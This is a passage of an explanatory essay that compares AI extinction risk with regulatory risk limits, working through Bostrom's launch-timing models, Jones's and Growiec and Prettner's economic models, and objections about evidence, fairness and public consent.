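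Regulators already allow larger risks when the person exposed benefits, as with medicines and, to a lesser extent, paid work. The FDA-approved label for lamotrigine, an epilepsy drug, warns of severe rashes and reports one rash-related death in a group of 1,983 children who took it alongside other medicines. That is a risk of about five in 10,000, or 500 times the figure the FDA uses for drug residues in meat, although the estimate rests on a single death and the true risk could be several times higher or lower. Doctors still prescribe the drug because uncontrolled seizures can also injure or kill.

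### How much extra life would offset the risk

Suppose that a person would otherwise live for *L* more years, that AI has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, and that it adds *g* years to the person's life if it does not. The person's life expectancy is unchanged when

(1 − *x*) × (*L* + *g*) = *L*, which gives *g* = *L* × *x* / (1 − *x*)

A person with 40 years left and a 2% risk of death from AI loses 0.8 expected years, and breaks even if AI otherwise adds about ten months to their life. At the EPA's presumptive limit of one in 10,000, the expected loss would be about 35 hours.

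| Years of life left | Extra years needed at 2% risk | Extra years needed at 10% risk | Highest risk that five extra years would offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 33% |
| 40 | 0.8 | 4.4 | 11% |
| 80 (a child) | 1.6 | 8.9 | 6% |

Older people have fewer years of life to lose, so the same medical advance would justify a larger risk to them if it came in time to help them.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept up to a 2% risk of human extinction from AI, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. He calls the highest such risk a person would tolerate that person's "Faust parameter". In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström warns against applying a Faust parameter to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

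### Bostrom's case for moving quickly

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks much larger risks could be worth taking. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he likens humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, and he rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine changes radically.

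His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, Bostrom assumes, AI will develop treatments that hold everyone's annual risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries. Life expectancy would then be 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. Launching increases life expectancy if

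(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any extinction risk below 97%.

This result depends heavily on AI abolishing ageing. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the cut-off would be 33%. Valuing the future less also lowers the cut-off. With a discount rate of 3% a year, which Bostrom uses in later versions, it falls from 97% to about 44%.

Bostrom remarks that one can also read the extinction probability as the expected fraction of humanity that dies. On that reading, the same calculation would justify a lottery that killed 90% of people so that the others could live for 1,400 years. Before the draw, everyone could expect to live another 140 years on average, longer than a newborn can expect now, so nobody would have an ex ante complaint. Most people would find such a lottery very hard to accept, which is a reason to doubt that life expectancy alone can determine whether a risk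 is justified.

The fuller models ask when to launch. Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but meanwhile people go on dying of other causes. In the first of these models, the best moment is when the extinction risk has fallen to

*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ is the annual death rate before the launch (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which research reduces the extinction risk. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105 and the best time to launch is after 9.4 years, when the risk is 19%. If the risk halves every year, the best time is after 3.9 years, when it is 3.4%. Even if research removed 90% of the risk every year, the best time to launch would be when the risk was about 1%, which is 100 times the EPA's limit.

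Bostrom also considers the case where safety research speeds up once developers have a finished system to study. The best plan is then often to finish the system quickly and pause for a few months or years before using it widely.

The best date differs from person to person. The next table applies the formula to a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

| Years of life left | Best wait | Extinction risk at launch |
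|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 months | 48% |
| 40 | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 80 (a child) | 15 years | 10% |

The formula assumes that a person's death rate is constant, so it probably understates how long a child could reasonably wait. Bostrom recognises the conflict and says that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch. He adds that giving priority to the worst off therefore favours launching sooner.

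Contractualism does not always favour the child. Under these assumptions, the older person would lose about 420 expected years of life if the launch came after 15 years instead of four months, while the child would lose about 330 if it came after four months instead of 15 years. If complaints are measured by expected years lost, the older person has the stronger complaint.

### What higher income is worth

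Economists compare risks with money using the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, divided by the size of the reduction. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 risk of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The Stanford economist Charles Jones writes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) that American agencies use about this value.

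At $10 million per statistical life, removing a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth $10, and removing a 2% risk is worth $200,000, more than twice America's annual output per person. The second figure is less reliable because people's choices about small risks are weak evidence of how much they would demand to accept a large one. Hardly anyone, for example, would accept certain death for $10 million.

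Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much extinction risk economic growth could justify. In his first example, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of extinction. If a life with 40 years left is worth $10 million, each year is worth $250,000, about six times the average American's annual consumption. As people grow richer, a year of life becomes more valuable relative to further consumption. They should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, because ten is the 10% growth rate divided by the 1% annual risk.

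How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The first four columns below come from Jones. The last column gives the largest one-off risk that even unlimited consumption could justify under his assumptions.

| Risk aversion | Years of use | Increase in consumption | Total extinction risk accepted | Limit with unlimited consumption |
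|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% | Any risk below 100% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% | 14% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% | 8% |

When risk aversion is 2, well-being has a ceiling. If an average American's life now scores 6, infinite wealth would raise it only to 7, so no amount of money would justify more than a one-in-seven chance of death. The results are also very sensitive to the level of risk. If each year of use carried a 2% risk instead of 1%, the best choice in every row would be not to use the AI.

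This ceiling does not apply to longer life. Jones points out that gains in lifespan are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, and finds that they can justify large risks even for cautious people. If every year of life counts equally, doubling a person's remaining years would justify a risk of up to 50%. This is why Bostrom's cut-offs are much higher than those in the more cautious rows of Jones's table.

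Growiec and Prettner reach a much stricter conclusion. In their main example, AI raises economic growth from 1.75% to 30% a year but may kill everyone at the start, and people discount the future at 3% a year. The highest acceptable risk is 45% if risk aversion is 1, 0.28% if it is 1.5 and 0.001% if it is 2. They consider 1.5 realistic, and the 0.28% risk it allows is still 28 times the EPA's limit.

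Their low figures depend on an extreme valuation of life. Working backwards from their results, they seem to have set today's consumption at about 47,000 times the level at which life is barely worth living. If risk aversion is 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, whereas Jones uses six. Repeating their calculation with his value gives very different answers:

| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk, Growiec and Prettner | The same scenario with Jones's value of life |
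|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

Only one of these six figures is below the EPA's limit of one in 10,000, and it requires valuing a year of life at tens of thousands of years of consumption. Economic models of this kind therefore offer little support for holding AI to existing regulatory limits, if everyone would receive the benefits.

Jones's 2025 paper does support spending heavily to make AI safer. He considers a 1% risk of extinction within ten years and assumes that spending could remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's national income would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of national income on safety every year for the decade. Spending at least 1% is worthwhile in most of his scenarios, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight. The exceptions mostly combine a low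 risk with safety work that achieves little.

Growiec and Prettner find that even people with a risk aversion of 1 would give up 87.5% of their consumption in every future year to avoid a 10% risk of immediate extinction. In an economy growing by 30% a year, giving up that much would only delay becoming rich by about seven years.

### Why people might still object

Nobody has shown that AI can stop ageing or make the economy grow by 30% a year. Yet in the calculation, even a very small chance of benefits this large can outweigh the risk. For someone with 40 years left, a one-in-1,700 chance of living for 1,400 years is enough to offset a 2% risk of death. Anyone could therefore justify almost any risk by promising a long enough life. Drug regulators avoid this problem by requiring evidence. The makers of lamotrigine had to show in trials that it reduced seizures before they could sell it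 for that purpose.

The benefits may also fail to reach some of the people who bear the risk. Bostrom's main models describe an average person, and Jones's basic model gives everyone the same increase in consumption. Someone who could not afford the new treatments and received none of the new wealth would still face the full 2% risk. If life is worth 10, that person has a complaint of 0.2 (2% of 10), and a contractualist cannot override it by adding up other people's small gains. But a single large gain might override it, because a dying patient whom AI would probably save has a far stronger complaint against a ban.

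A harder problem for developers is that the same benefits might be available later at a lower risk. Contractualists compare a principle with its alternatives, so a launch is not justified just because it is better for everyone than never having AI. In Bostrom's model, launching immediately at a 50% risk gives the average person an expected 700 years of life. Waiting 9.4 years while the risk falls by 10% a year gives about 910. That person could reasonably reject an immediate launch, even though it is much better than the 40 years they can expect without AI.

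This reply assumes that a pause would work. Bostrom lists many ways it could go wrong. For example, development might move to less careful countries or secret military programmes, or a temporary ban might become permanent. But he accepts that if ordinary medicine slowed ageing first, people could reasonably wait much longer for AI.

A different objection is about consent. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge, saving five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks the passengers, whereas AI companies have not asked the public. But Häggström accepts that the medical rule of informed consent is hard to apply to a technology that affects everybody. Giving each person a veto would stop almost every large project, but without one people could not opt out. He wants a democratic decision by voters who understand the danger. *Full speed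 ahead!*, his reply to Bostrom, suggests that developers should at least need the support of a solid majority of the world's population, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, raised a related objection in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He said the surgery analogy leaves out the patient's own preferences, such as wanting their children to have happy lives and the world to continue, which a count of healthy years omits. Bostrom answered that a patient can make the final decision and still find an analysis of the trade-offs useful. He also said that he "would not argue that this is the correct stance", and that concern for people now alive might be one part of a more complete view.

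Under contractualism, a principle fails if anyone could reasonably reject it, so actual consent is not strictly required. One such principle would let a company impose a serious risk of death on everybody whenever its own calculations showed a net benefit. People could reasonably reject that principle without disputing the calculation in a particular case, because it would also expose them to every company that got its calculation wrong.

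Individuals would accept very different risks. Half of the respondents in the Australian survey turned down 20 extra years of life rather than accept a 1% risk of catastrophe, although 20 years is about 50 times what someone with 40 years left would need to break even. By contrast, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an earlier analysis, found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that people who care only about their own survival should accept more. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to make the decision, and suspect that these people are unusually willing to gamble. In their model, a leader with a risk aversion of 1 would accept 160 times the extinction risk that a citizen with a risk aversion of 1.5 would.
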